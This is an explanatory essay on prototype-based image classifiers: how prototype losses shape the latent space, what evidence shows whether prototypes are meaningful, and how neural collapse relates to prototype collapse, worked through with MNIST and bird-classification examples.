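# Do the prototypes found in a classifier's latent space reflect meaningful structure?

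## What a prototype in a classifier is, and what would make it meaningful

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a set of bird species. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and most of the network is an encoder, a long chain of simple numerical operations that turns the picture into a list of numbers, called a vector. The space of all these vectors is the latent space, or embedding space. The classifier's last step picks the label using only the vector.

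A prototype is a reference vector in a classifier's latent space, usually belonging to one class. A prototype-based classifier scores the classes by how close the input's vector is to each prototype. This approach is appealing because people can often turn a prototype into a picture and use it to explain a decision, for example that an image was classified as a 6 because it resembles the 6 in the picture. But the picture cannot show whether the prototype captures something real in the data or only a pattern created by the labels, the training objective or chance.

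### One digit, from pixels to label

The running example is a small network from *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017). It classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images of handwritten digits. Each training image has a class label, the digit that the writer meant. The encoder compresses each image's 784 pixel values into 40 numbers between 0 and 1.

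In an ordinary classifier, a final linear layer would come next. It holds 40 weights for each of the ten digits. To score a digit, it multiplies each of the 40 numbers by the matching weight and adds the products. A function called softmax turns the ten scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. The penalty is 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 0.0001 at 99.99%. It depends only on that probability, so a 6 with a fat loop and a 6 with a thin one get the same penalty if the network gives both the same probability of being a 6.

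Li and colleagues put 15 prototypes, each a vector of 40 numbers, between the encoder and the final layer. A forward pass, meaning one run from picture to label, then goes like this:

1. The encoder turns the image into its vector of 40 numbers.
2. The prototype layer computes the squared distance from this vector to each of the 15 prototypes (subtract coordinate by coordinate, square, add up).
3. The final layer multiplies the 15 distances by a table of weights and sums them into ten class scores.
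4. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of -25.66 towards the class 0. The weight is negative because a large distance means a poor match. Suppose the vector of a handwritten 6 lies at a squared distance of 1 from this prototype and 0.1 from a prototype that looks like a 6, which has a weight of -11.20 towards the class 6 (the weights are real, the distances invented). The class 0 then loses 25.66 points, while the class 6 loses only 1.12. So the network lowers the score of every digit that the image doesn't resemble, and chooses the digit that loses the least. For the test image of a 6 that Li and colleagues follow through the network, the three smallest distances are to the three prototypes that look like 6s, and the network gives the class 6 a probability of 99.99%.

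Classifying by distance to prototypes is closer to using an ordinary linear layer than it seems. The squared distance between a vector z and a prototype p equals |z|² - 2z·p + |p|². If each class has one prototype and the nearest one wins, |z|² is the same for every class and drops out of the comparison. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the coordinates of z plus a constant, which is a linear layer with weights given by the prototype. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 486 medical imaging studies, warns that comparison with prototypes does not by itself make a model more interpretable than a linear classifier. It argues that interpretability depends on how researchers constrain, ground and validate the prototypes.

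### Three things that go by the name

Li and colleagues already complained that the word "prototype" was overloaded, and it has not become less so. Three uses matter.

Their own prototypes stand for whole inputs, and the pictures come from a decoder, a second part of the network that learns to turn vectors back into images. The 15 MNIST prototypes decode into mostly legible digits (three 6s, three 2s, two 3s and one of each of the others), but the decoder generated these images, and no one wrote the digits they show. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) also reports that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototype images when the training data are natural photographs.

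Chen and colleagues' network, ProtoPNet, has no decoder and uses part prototypes, which it compares with patches of an image. It converts a photograph of a bird into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, one per patch. Each of 200 species has ten prototypes, and the network compares each prototype with all 49 patches and keeps only the best match. It converts the squared distance d² of that match into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. A weighted sum of these scores determines the predicted species. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow, which correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31 if ε is neglected. After learning the prototypes, ProtoPNet replaces each one with the nearest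 patch vector from a training image of its class, a step called prototype projection, and that patch is shown as the prototype's picture. The picture may still be misleading because, as Le and colleagues point out, a patch's vector can depend on pixels well outside the displayed box.

The remaining use needs no special training. The prototypes are simply the averages of each class's vectors in an ordinary, already trained encoder. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) compute them this way for pretrained models of images, sound and text in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*. They find that choosing the class whose average is closest in direction to the input's vector gives results close to those of a trained linear layer. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) introduce a method called KMEx in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*.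 KMEx runs a clustering algorithm within each class to get several centres instead of one, then replaces the final layer with a rule that picks the class of the nearest centre. It illustrates each centre with the training images closest to it.

Le and colleagues would not count all of this as prototype learning, because their survey excludes methods that compare inputs with a frozen set of vectors that played no part in training. But class centres are a useful comparison for that reason. ProtoPNet's training includes terms that pull inputs towards the prototypes of their own class, so some clustering around those prototypes is expected. An encoder trained without prototypes has no such terms in its training.

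### What the proponents promise

The argument for prototypes began as an objection to explaining networks after the fact. Li and colleagues object that one can easily invent several conflicting but convincing explanations of a single decision, none of them the true reason. They describe their own network's explanations as "loyal to what the network actually computes". Chen and colleagues likewise stress that ProtoPNet's explanations are "actually used during classification", and they claim that the network reasons in a way "qualitatively similar to the way ornithologists, physicians, and others" explain hard cases. They also say that training gives the latent space "a semantically meaningful clustering structure".

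In *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on part prototypes, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) divide the usual argument into three claims: the decision layer is a simple linear model, the decision rests solely on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. Anyone can check the first two by reading the code, but the third depends on what training produced. Chen and colleagues themselves found prototypes, usually of background, whose nearest training patches came from a mixture of species, and they provide a way to prune them.

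### Three questions inside "meaningful"

One question is whether a prototype reflects structure in the inputs that the label alone does not dictate. Subclass structure, meaning groups within a class that the labels don't mention, would be better evidence of this than the existence of a class average or the separation of classes in the latent space. Every group of vectors has an average, even a random group of MNIST images, and cross-entropy rewards the encoder for separating the classes.

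The three 6s in the running case look like an example. Li and colleagues read them as writing habits, because the loop ends at the bottom in two of them and more to the side in the other. That may well be right, but it rests on three drawings judged by eye. This encoder also had to give a decoder enough detail to redraw each image, so training favoured keeping the shape of the loop whether or not classification required it. The final layer gives the three nearly equal weights towards the class 6 (-11.12, -10.56 and -11.20).

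Class centres can also miss real structure, such as the directions in which members of a class stray from its centre. Avidan and colleagues took the vectors that DINOv3, a large vision model, gives to the thousand classes of the ImageNet photo collection. They rotated each class at random about its own centre, which left the centres and the spread of each class unchanged. Average accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%. The errors had occurred because members of a class tended to stray towards the centres of a few rival classes. In a language model, the rivals often made sense, such as "food" and "delicious" for "cookie".

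Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. For a prototype, this means that the model uses it in the way its picture suggests. The last of Li and colleagues' 15 prototypes decodes into a 2, but its weight is -2.69 towards the class 2, -4.82 towards 7 and -4.14 towards 8, so distance from this prototype counts more heavily against a 7 or an 8 than against a 2. Li and colleagues suggest that the drawing would pass for a 7 without its tail and for an 8 with two ends joined, but the weights would be hard to guess from the picture. Gautam and colleagues find that most existing prototype models contain prototypes that the classifier never uses for any prediction, and these explain nothing, however realistic they look.

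Recognition is the question of whether people see in the prototype what the model responds to. A patch showing a bird's head has a colour, an outline and a texture, and a high similarity score does not show which of them produced the match. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes a ProtoPNet prototype for which hue matters more than shape. A birdwatcher who thought the beak produced the match would be mistaken, even though the patch is genuine and the model does rely on it.

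Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, state that for ProtoPNet's explanations to work, the network must give two patches a high similarity score if and only if they look similar to a person. They showed that this condition can fail in both directions. Noise too faint to see made a head prototype match a bird's stomach, and image compression that people barely notice changed the scores a great deal.

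Whether a classifier uses a prototype and whether people recognise it are worth treating separately because they require different evidence. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) restates Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is the degree to which an explanation convinces a reader. An explanation may convince every reader without describing anything the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement.

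### Arbitrary or spurious

A prototype can fail to be meaningful by being arbitrary or spurious, and the difference matters. It is arbitrary if a prototype from another training run, or a random vector, would have worked as well, and spurious if it captures a real regularity but the wrong one.

If a prototype isn't arbitrary, a second training run should produce a prototype with the same inputs near it. Its coordinates can differ, because rotating the whole latent space, prototypes included, may change all 40 numbers of each prototype while leaving every distance, and so every prediction, the same. The comparison should also include networks that have learned nothing, because an analysis can find apparent structure in those too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish, gives an example.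 When a language model with random weights read 300 sentences from film reviews, a standard analysis still found internal activity that correlated with the reviewers' sentiment. The paper proposes running the same analysis on a randomised network and counting only the difference. A harder problem remains even then, because several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well. For example, two sets of 15 prototypes might divide the 6s differently but give the same accuracy, which would then be no reason to prefer either set.

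Spurious prototypes can pass all of these tests. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned to classify the shapes by their position. A prototype from such a network, such as a pale blob at the top right, would presumably reappear on every run, outperform any random vector, and work on new images from the same source. Performance dropped to chance only when Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes. They call such a feature a shortcut. Their other examples include a network that identified cows by the grass and a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the image.

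Researchers use "spurious" in different ways. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) write that the term conventionally means, in statistics, a non-causal relationship that arises from coincidence or confounding, but that machine-learning researchers tend to judge a correlation by its effects in practice. Under the division above, a coincidence that disappears on the next run counts as arbitrary, and only patterns that recur count as spurious. What counts as "wrong" depends on the purpose, and Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

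### Which evidence bears on which question

Five kinds of evidence recur in the literature. One is two-dimensional plots made with methods such as t-SNE and UMAP, which are designed to keep neighbouring points close together.

| Evidence | What the researcher does | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Derives where training must place vectors and prototypes | Structure: which patterns would appear whatever the inputs were like |
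| Controls that remove meaning | Shuffles labels, substitutes random prototypes or untrained encoders, repeats runs | Structure: whether a prototype is arbitrary |
| Altered images | Deletes a region, moves the object, adds noise, and watches the scores | Use: whether the picture shows what drives the decision, and whether that is a shortcut |
| Human judgement | Asks people to name, match or rate prototypes, or to decide with their help | Recognition |
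| Two-dimensional plots | Draws the latent vectors on a plane | None by itself; it can suggest a hypothesis about structure |

Researchers gather some of these more often than others. Of the 101 studies that Le and colleagues examined closely, 26 use example parts or example cases as explanations. Four of the 26 test whether the explanations are faithful, and two test them with people. Most of the others show a few hand-picked images, check heatmaps against lesions that experts marked, or report scores for the prototypes themselves.

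The table deliberately omits accuracy. When Li and colleagues replaced their prototype layer with an ordinary layer of the same size, accuracy on the MNIST test images went from 99.22% to 99.24%. Using prototypes reduced accuracy very little, but because the network did just as well without them, its accuracy is not evidence that they are meaningful.

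## What prototype losses do to the latent space

A prototype layer left accuracy almost unchanged on the handwritten digits, but it can still change where the encoder places its vectors, because prototype networks are trained with a different loss, the number that training lowers. In an ordinary classifier, the loss is usually the cross-entropy. Prototype networks add terms that depend on the distances between inputs and prototypes. Each term is multiplied by a weight that the designers set.

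Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, shifts each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The parameters include both the encoder's weights and the prototypes' coordinates, so training can bring an input's encoding and a prototype closer together by moving either one.

### The digit network's loss

Li and colleagues train the encoder, decoder, prototypes and final layer together. Their loss is

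E + 0.05 R + 0.05 R₁ + 0.05 R₂

Write zᵢ for the vector of image i and pⱼ for prototype j, with n images and m prototypes. The terms are:

- E is the cross-entropy, averaged over the images.
- R is the reconstruction error, meaning the squared difference between an image and the decoder's redrawing of it, summed over pixels and averaged over images.
- R₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ |pⱼ - zᵢ|² ties every prototype to some input.
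- R₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ |zᵢ - pⱼ|² ties every input to some prototype.

R₁ and R₂ use the same distances but penalise different faults. A prototype stranded far from all the data raises R₁ and leaves R₂ alone, since it is no image's nearest prototype. An odd image far from every prototype raises R₂ and leaves R₁ alone. (Searching all 55,000 training images at every step would be slow, so for R₁ Li and colleagues search only the current random batch of 250.)

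Only the loss term E depends on the labels. R₂ pulls a 6 towards the nearest prototype even if that prototype decodes into a 0. Some of the grouping in this network could therefore come from how the images look rather than from their labels.

Li and colleagues tested R₁ and R₂ on computer-generated pictures of cars seen from 11 angles. Each angle was a class, and the model had 11 prototypes. With both terms, the prototypes decoded into recognisable cars. Without R₁, they looked like no real image, whether or not R₂ was present. When only R₂ was removed, some prototypes resembled each other and the set did not represent the full range of inputs. Li and colleagues conclude that R₂ encourages the prototypes to spread out. It can do so only while the inputs are spread out in the latent space, and R₂ also pulls the inputs together.

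The decoded cars all had the same "average" colour. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network learned that colour is irrelevant to the angle. The set-up may also have contributed, because with one prototype per angle, cars of every colour had to share a prototype, and R₂ favoured vectors that left colour out.

### ProtoPNet's loss and its three stages

Chen and colleagues train ProtoPNet in three stages, which they sometimes repeat. The first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes to lower

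cross-entropy + 0.8 Clst + 0.08 Sep

The weights are those that Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning*, attribute to ProtoPNet. Clst is the cluster loss and Sep the separation loss:

- Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min |z - p|², where z ranges over the patches of image i and p over the ten prototypes of its own class.
- Sep = -(1/n) Σᵢ min |z - p|², where z ranges over the same patches and p over the 1,990 prototypes of the other 199 species.

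Because of the minus sign, lowering Sep means increasing the distance to other classes' prototypes. Unlike R₁ and R₂, both terms use the labels.

During this stage the final layer stays frozen. Each prototype has a weight of 1 towards its own class and -0.5 towards every other class, so a patch that lands near another species' prototype lowers the score of the correct species, and training can correct this only by moving vectors. In the digit network, where the final layer is free to learn, one prototype that looked like a 2 became tied more strongly to the classes 7 and 8 than to the class 2. Freezing the layer prevents this at first, but it also means the designers decide which class each prototype stands for.

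The second stage, prototype projection, replaces the learned prototypes with real patch vectors. This could change predictions, so Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when it doesn't. Each prototype must move only a short way compared with its distance from the image's nearest patch, and the winning class must lead the runner-up by at least 2m log((1 + δ)(2 - δ)). Here m is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, between 0 and 1, controls how far the prototypes may move. The product inside the logarithm always exceeds 2, so with ten prototypes per class the lead must be more than 20 log 2, or about 13.9 points. In their example, one close match to a woodpecker's head adds about 6.5 points. The theorem also assumes that the weights between a prototype and other classes are 0, whereas training starts them at -0.5. Projection may well be harmless for many images that don't meet these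 conditions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The last stage freezes the encoder and prototypes and retrains only the final layer. Its loss is the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the absolute values of the weights connecting each prototype to classes other than its own. The penalty drives those weights from -0.5 towards 0, so the network relies less on missing features, such as the absence of species B's wing, to identify species A. This stage changes neither the latent vectors nor the prototypes, so any clusters in the latent space come from the earlier stages.

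### Which vectors move

For an input vector z and a prototype p, the gradient of |z - p|² is 2(z - p) with respect to z and 2(p - z) with respect to p. Gradient descent steps against these gradients, so it pulls z and p towards each other with equal strength, in proportion to the distance between them. It updates p directly but moves z only by changing the encoder's weights, which shifts other vectors as well.

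Because Clst takes a minimum, it pulls together only the closest patch and prototype for each image. An image has 49 patches and its class has ten prototypes, so only the smallest of 490 distances counts. The term doesn't pull on the other 48 patches or nine prototypes. If a bird's head lies close to one prototype, its wing can be anywhere in the latent space. A tight cluster around a prototype therefore contains one selected patch from each of many images, and we may learn little from it about the rest of those images.

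The cross-entropy acts on more prototypes than the cluster loss does. All ten of a class's similarity scores count towards the class, so the cross-entropy pulls each of the ten prototypes and its own best-matching patch together. The similarity score pulls hardest on patches that already match, whereas the cluster loss, which uses the squared distance, pulls hardest on distant ones. For a patch z at distance d from a prototype, the gradient of ProtoPNet's similarity score with respect to z has length 2/(d(1 + d²)) if ε is negligible. For the two sparrow heads discussed earlier, with squared distances of 0.02 and 0.31, this is about 14 and 2.7, while the gradient of the squared distance has length 0.28 and 1.1.

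The cross-entropy's pull shrinks in proportion to the probability that the network gives to wrong classes, and it is almost gone at 99.99% confidence in the right answer. The cluster loss does not weaken this way, so it goes on compressing a class long after the network classifies it correctly.

The separation loss pushes vectors apart. Like the pull, this push grows with distance, so it is strongest between vectors that are already far apart. In ProtoPNet, the encoder's last step limits these distances by keeping every coordinate between 0 and 1.

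A separation term doesn't guarantee class-specific prototypes. Li, Rudolf and colleagues found that their Euclidean prototypes had not become class-specific, judging by the training patches closest to them. But their Euclidean models may simply have trained badly. With a DenseNet-121 encoder, they reached 33.6% accuracy on the bird photographs, while Chen and colleagues report 80.2% for ProtoPNet with the same type of encoder.

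### A class with two subgroups

To see what these terms do to subclass structure, suppose the latent space is a plane and each input has a single vector instead of 49 patches. Class A has two equally large subgroups, one at (-1, 0) and one at (1, 0).

If the encoder is fixed, only the prototypes can move. A single prototype is best placed at the mean, (0, 0), where the average squared distance is 1. Two prototypes, one on each subgroup, reduce that distance to 0. The cluster loss therefore favors two prototypes, and their positions reveal a real division in the data.

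Now suppose that the encoder trains as well, with one prototype at (0, 0), and that each step moves every input a fifth of the way towards it. The pulls on the prototype from left and right cancel, so it stays where it is. After ten steps the subgroups are at about -0.11 and 0.11, and the average squared distance is 0.01. With more steps the distance approaches 0, the same value that two prototypes achieve, so minimising the cluster loss no longer requires two.

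Adding a second class changes less than one might expect. In this example, class B has as many inputs as class A, all at (0, 2), and a prototype at the same point. The table uses ProtoPNet's weights and averages over both classes, so the first cluster loss is 0.5 instead of 1.

| Arrangement of class A | Clst | Sep | 0.8 Clst + 0.08 Sep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroups apart, one prototype at (0, 0) | 0.5 | -4.5 | 0.04 |
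| Subgroups apart, a prototype on each | 0 | -5 | -0.40 |
| Both subgroups and one prototype at (0, 0) | 0 | -4 | -0.32 |
| Both subgroups and one prototype at (1, 0) | 0 | -5 | -0.40 |
| Both subgroups and one prototype at (0, -1) | 0 | -9 | -0.72 |

Keeping the subgroups apart is better than merging them at (0, 0), but only because their outer positions are farther from class B. Merging them at (1, 0) is equally good, and merging them at (0, -1) is better. The separation loss decreases with distance from the other class, so a merged class can lower it by moving away.

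ProtoPNet's cross-entropy can even be lower when a class's subgroups merge. Suppose class A has two subgroups with one prototype each, and a good match scores 3.95, as for the sparrow's head. If the subgroups stay apart, an input from one scores 3.95 on its own prototype and about 0.22 on the other, at a squared distance of 4. If the subgroups and their prototypes all merge, the input scores 3.95 on both prototypes, and the class's total rises from about 4.2 to 7.9.

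ProtoPNet can still keep different parts of the same bird separate. One prototype can match the head and another the wing, so both score well without the two parts becoming alike. The pressure to merge applies to alternatives, such as two plumages of one species that never appear on the same bird. Real encoders are also limited in where they can place vectors, so two groups that look very different may be hard to merge.

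The decoder in the digit network also helps keep different shapes of the same digit apart in the latent space. If two shapes of 6 had the same latent vector, the decoder's best output for both would be their average. For two equally common shapes that differ in 20 pixels, black in one and white in the other, this would cause a reconstruction error of at least 5 per image. The trained network's average error was 4.22. ProtoPNet has no decoder, so it has no such penalty.

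Pulling more prototypes at once doesn't preserve the subgroups either. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) want each prototype to represent several training patches, so that people can see what the patches have in common. They replace the cluster loss with one that pulls the k nearest prototypes of the class towards each image. Their version of ProtoPNet uses k = 10, which is every prototype in the class. They also turn each prototype into a ball and penalise its squared radius. In the example, if the balls are very small and k = 2, each input pulls both prototypes, and the best position for both is the mean, (0, 0), even with a fixed encoder.

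Once two prototypes coincide, they may never separate. *DDCL* (2026), a paper on clustering without labels, proves that under one common loss, coinciding prototypes have gradients in the same direction, so nothing drives them apart. It also argues that a loss with soft assignments, in which each input belongs partly to several prototypes, would separate them. Its explanation is hard to follow, because that loss also minimises the prototypes' variance, which would by itself bring them together.

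The contrast between fixed and trainable encoders also appears in large models. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues, 2025) studied self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled images by assigning altered copies of an image to the same prototypes. Of the 60,000 prototypes in a model called DINO, only 908 were distinct, counting prototypes within about 13 degrees of each other as one. When Arteaga and colleagues trained the prototypes separately from the encoder, by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to its vectors, the near-duplicates disappeared. These models are trained without class labels and with other losses, so the result supports the general point about joint training more than any claim about ProtoPNet.

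### Cosine and probabilistic similarities

Many newer models compare directions instead of positions. The cosine similarity of z and p is the cosine of the angle θ between them, z·p/(|z||p|). It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and -1 for opposite directions. Its gradient with respect to z is perpendicular to z and has length sin θ/|z|. Training therefore turns z towards p without favouring any particular length. For a given |z|, the gradient is largest at 90 degrees and zero at 180.

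In the example, the subgroups at (-1, 0) and (1, 0) point in opposite directions, so their mean has no direction. Any single prototype has an average cosine similarity of 0 with class A, while two prototypes can reach 1. A trainable encoder can again turn both subgroups to face the same way and reach 1 with a single prototype, so changing the similarity measure does not prevent the encoder from making the second prototype unnecessary.

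Cosine similarity makes the loss terms easier to balance because it stays between -1 and 1, whereas squared distances can be very large. For this reason, *Interpretable Affordance Detection on 3D Point Clouds with Probabilistic Prototypes* (2025), which labels parts of objects by how someone could use them, drops the weights on the cluster and separation losses. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) keeps adjustable weights on its cosine versions of these losses and selects models by validation accuracy, so how tight the resulting clusters are depends partly on which settings classified best.

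A probabilistic prototype describes a whole region of the latent space. In Ma, Zhu and colleagues' *ProtoGCD* (2025), which sorts partly labelled images into known and new classes, each class has one prototype μ, the mean direction of a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere. The probability that an image with latent vector z belongs to class k is proportional to exp(μₖ·z/τ), where τ is a constant called the temperature. For a labelled image of class k, the cross-entropy pulls z in the direction (μₖ - μ̄)/τ, where μ̄ is the average of all the prototypes weighted by their current probabilities. The classification loss therefore attracts inputs to their own prototype and repels them from the others, so a cluster can form around a prototype even without a cluster loss.

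Gaussian prototypes, which Li, Rudolf and colleagues also compare, have a centre and a learned width in each direction. Their similarity score is the height of the bell curve at z. With a width of σ in every direction, the pull on an input at distance r is proportional to r exp(-r²/2σ²). The pull peaks at r = σ and falls to about 5% of the peak at 3σ, so distant inputs hardly move. A cluster loss based on this score still favours merging the two subgroups. A wide Gaussian at (0, 0) could cover both where they are, but merging them and narrowing the curve would raise its peak, in principle without limit.

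Each HyperPG prototype combines an anchor direction with a target cosine similarity to it. Suppose the anchor is (0, 1) and the target similarity is 0. The prototype then responds most strongly to vectors at right angles to the anchor, which include both (-1, 0) and (1, 0). A single prototype can therefore match two groups on opposite sides of the latent space, so the number of prototypes need not equal the number of groups, even when the encoder separates the groups.

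### Terms that keep prototypes apart and in use

Because the cluster loss gives so little reason to keep several prototypes, many designers add a diversity loss, which penalises prototypes of one class for being too similar. Jose, Chiam and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoPointNet*, classify how a patient's upper and lower teeth meet, using pairs of 3D scans from 140 patients for training. Each class has four prototypes, and for each of five classification tasks the loss is

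cross-entropy + 0.1 cluster + 0.3 separation + 0.01 diversity + 0.01 coverage

For each pair of prototypes p and p' in a class, the diversity term is a hinge function, max(0, 0.3 - |p - p'|). It is 0 when the prototypes are at least 0.3 apart and rises linearly as they get closer. Because all prototypes have length 1, a distance of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of only about 17 degrees.

The diversity penalty is also small. Two identical prototypes add 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 to the loss, about as much as the cross-entropy falls when the probability of the correct label rises from 99.7% to 100%. A modest gain in classification could outweigh the penalty. Jose and colleagues compare different input features and classifier heads but do not test the model without the penalty, so its effect is unclear.

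Their coverage term penalises the distance from each prototype to the nearest vector of its class in the current batch. This is Li and colleagues' R₁, applied class by class. It pulls prototypes towards their class even when the cluster loss does not move them because they are never the nearest prototype to any vector.

The two terms keep the prototypes separate and in use, but neither makes them correspond to real subgroups or to any other difference between the inputs. In the two-dimensional example, if class A's prototypes are at (-0.15, 0) and (0.15, 0) and the encoder maps half the class to each, the cluster, diversity and coverage terms are all 0. This holds whether the halves are the original subgroups or random mixtures of both.

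Other diversity terms space the prototypes differently. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (Narayanan and Bergen, 2026) sets a minimum distance between prototypes separately for each input variable, such as each variable in a set of climate maps. A term called KoLeo pushes each prototype away from its nearest neighbour, however far apart they are. It averages -log d over the prototypes, where d is the distance to the nearest other prototype, so it grows without limit as two prototypes meet. According to Arteaga and colleagues, a version of the self-supervised model iBOT with this term kept 7,895 of 8,192 prototypes distinct, compared with 3,057 in the original. They warn that too much weight on the term can harm the encoder.

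*MedFormer-UR* (2026), a classifier for medical images, penalises a power of the absolute cosine similarity between prototypes of the same class. The penalty is lowest when the prototypes are at right angles. In the example, the correct prototypes for the subgroups are at (-1, 0) and (1, 0). Their cosine similarity is -1, so they would incur the maximum penalty, the same as two identical prototypes.

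### Prototypes at right angles by design

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *This Looks Distinctly Like That* that penalties of this kind are outweighed by the cross-entropy loss late in training, when it compresses each class. They replace the penalty with a strict rule that each class's prototypes have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. Without the rule, accuracy on the bird photographs fell from 88.4% to 85.2%, and a score for how consistently prototypes mark the same parts fell from 76.8 to 65.0.

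The rule creates a new ambiguity, which Jia and colleagues acknowledge. Their basic class score is the sum of the squared dot products of z with each prototype. If z = (1, 0) and the prototypes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the score is 1 + 0 = 1. Rotating both prototypes by 45 degrees gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The score stays 1 for any other rotation, and the same is true of every other input of length 1. The data may determine the plane that the prototypes span, but the individual prototypes are arbitrary, and each rotation could come with different pictures. Learned weights on the prototypes remove some of this freedom. Jia and colleagues also add two terms that favour compact image regions with little overlap, so the resulting prototypes partly reflect that preference.

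*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and fixes every prototype before training begins. Each class has five coordinate axes of the latent space as its prototypes, and its target is an equal mixture of the five. The encoder learns to map images to their class's target, with cross-entropy as the only loss. The prototypes are arranged perfectly regularly, but because this arrangement is chosen in advance, it isn't evidence of structure among the birds.

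The targets also affect how many prototypes an image activates. An image has a cosine similarity of 1 with the target if it activates all five of its class's prototypes equally, but only 1/√5, or about 0.45, if it activates just one. Training therefore favours five active prototypes whether or not the class has five distinctive parts. When Carretero and colleagues allotted ten prototypes to each class, a few began to respond to uninformative areas or the background.

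Prototypes at right angles to each other in the latent space still often responded to the same parts of the image, until the model was also designed to favour different parts. Carretero and colleagues measured how often a class's prototypes peak at the same spot, with 0% meaning five different places and 100% meaning a single place. In a version of the model with no competition between prototypes, the score was 77.3% for birds, or about 1.9 distinct places out of five, and it ranged from 72.1% to 93.6% across five datasets. They then kept the same fixed prototypes but added a softmax at each location, which makes the prototypes share a total activation of 1, so one can rise only if others fall. The scores dropped to between 0.1% and 4.9%.

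### What a tidy cluster is evidence of

A network trained with cluster (Clst) and separation (Sep) losses should have tight, well-separated clusters around its prototypes, because forming them lowers the loss. Finding these clusters shows that training worked, but not that the network discovered them in the data. Chen and colleagues describe the clustering in ProtoPNet as semantically meaningful, although the only information about meaning in Clst and Sep is the class label.

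The way a class divides among its prototypes is potentially more informative, because the cluster loss can reach 0 with any division. If one prototype collected a species' males and another its females, the loss would not have required that split. Prototype training might still have contributed little to it. Chen and colleagues start from encoders already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and images that start close together tend to share a nearest prototype from the first step. In the example, two prototypes would probably divide class A correctly just because the subgroups started two units apart. To find out what prototype training added, a researcher would have to cluster the same images in the original encoder's latent space and check whether the split was already there.

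## Why a class can shrink to a single prototype

The cluster loss is designed to compress each class. But an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy alone also compresses its classes if training goes on long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this effect neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. It leaves the classifier with roughly one prototype per class, even though the classifier wasn't designed to have prototypes. Some researchers also attribute prototype collapse, in which several prototypes of one class become nearly identical, to neural collapse. There is strong evidence that neural collapse occurs, but much weaker evidence that it causes prototype collapse.

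### Four changes late in training

Training normally continues after a network classifies every training image correctly, because the cross-entropy keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. Papyan and colleagues studied this late phase in three network families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet. Each dataset had the same number of images in every class, and each network trained for 300 or 350 passes through its dataset. For each pairing of network and dataset, they tried 10 or 25 learning rates and kept the most accurate result, training 480 networks in total.

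They recorded each image's last-layer features, the single vector that the final linear layer receives. Four things happened as training went on:

- The vectors of each class drew in towards their mean, until the variation within a class was negligible.
- The class means moved towards an even arrangement, with equal lengths and equal angles when measured from their common average.
- The final layer's weights for each class came to point in the same direction as that class's mean.
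- The network's decisions came to agree with a simple rule, which picks the class whose mean is nearest.

The classes went on shrinking well after accuracy on the training images had passed 99.9% (99.6% for ImageNet).

### Measuring the variation within a class

To track the shrinking, Papyan and colleagues compare two covariance matrices, which record how much a set of vectors varies in each direction. Σ_W describes how images vary around their own class mean, and Σ_B how the class means vary around their common average. With C classes, the measure is

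Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and † marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only in the directions where it isn't zero. For two classes on a line, with means at -1 and 1 and a variance of 0.01 around each, the measure is (0.01/1)/2 = 0.005.

The pseudo-inverse makes the measure ignore any direction in which the class means don't differ. Ten class means differ in at most nine directions, while the last-layer features of ResNet18, one of the networks in the study, have 512 dimensions. In the earlier example, class A has subgroups at (-1, 0) and (1, 0), and class B is at (0, 2). The class means differ only vertically and the subgroups only horizontally, so the measure is 0 even though the subgroups are two units apart. A low value is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for a class having no subgroups left.

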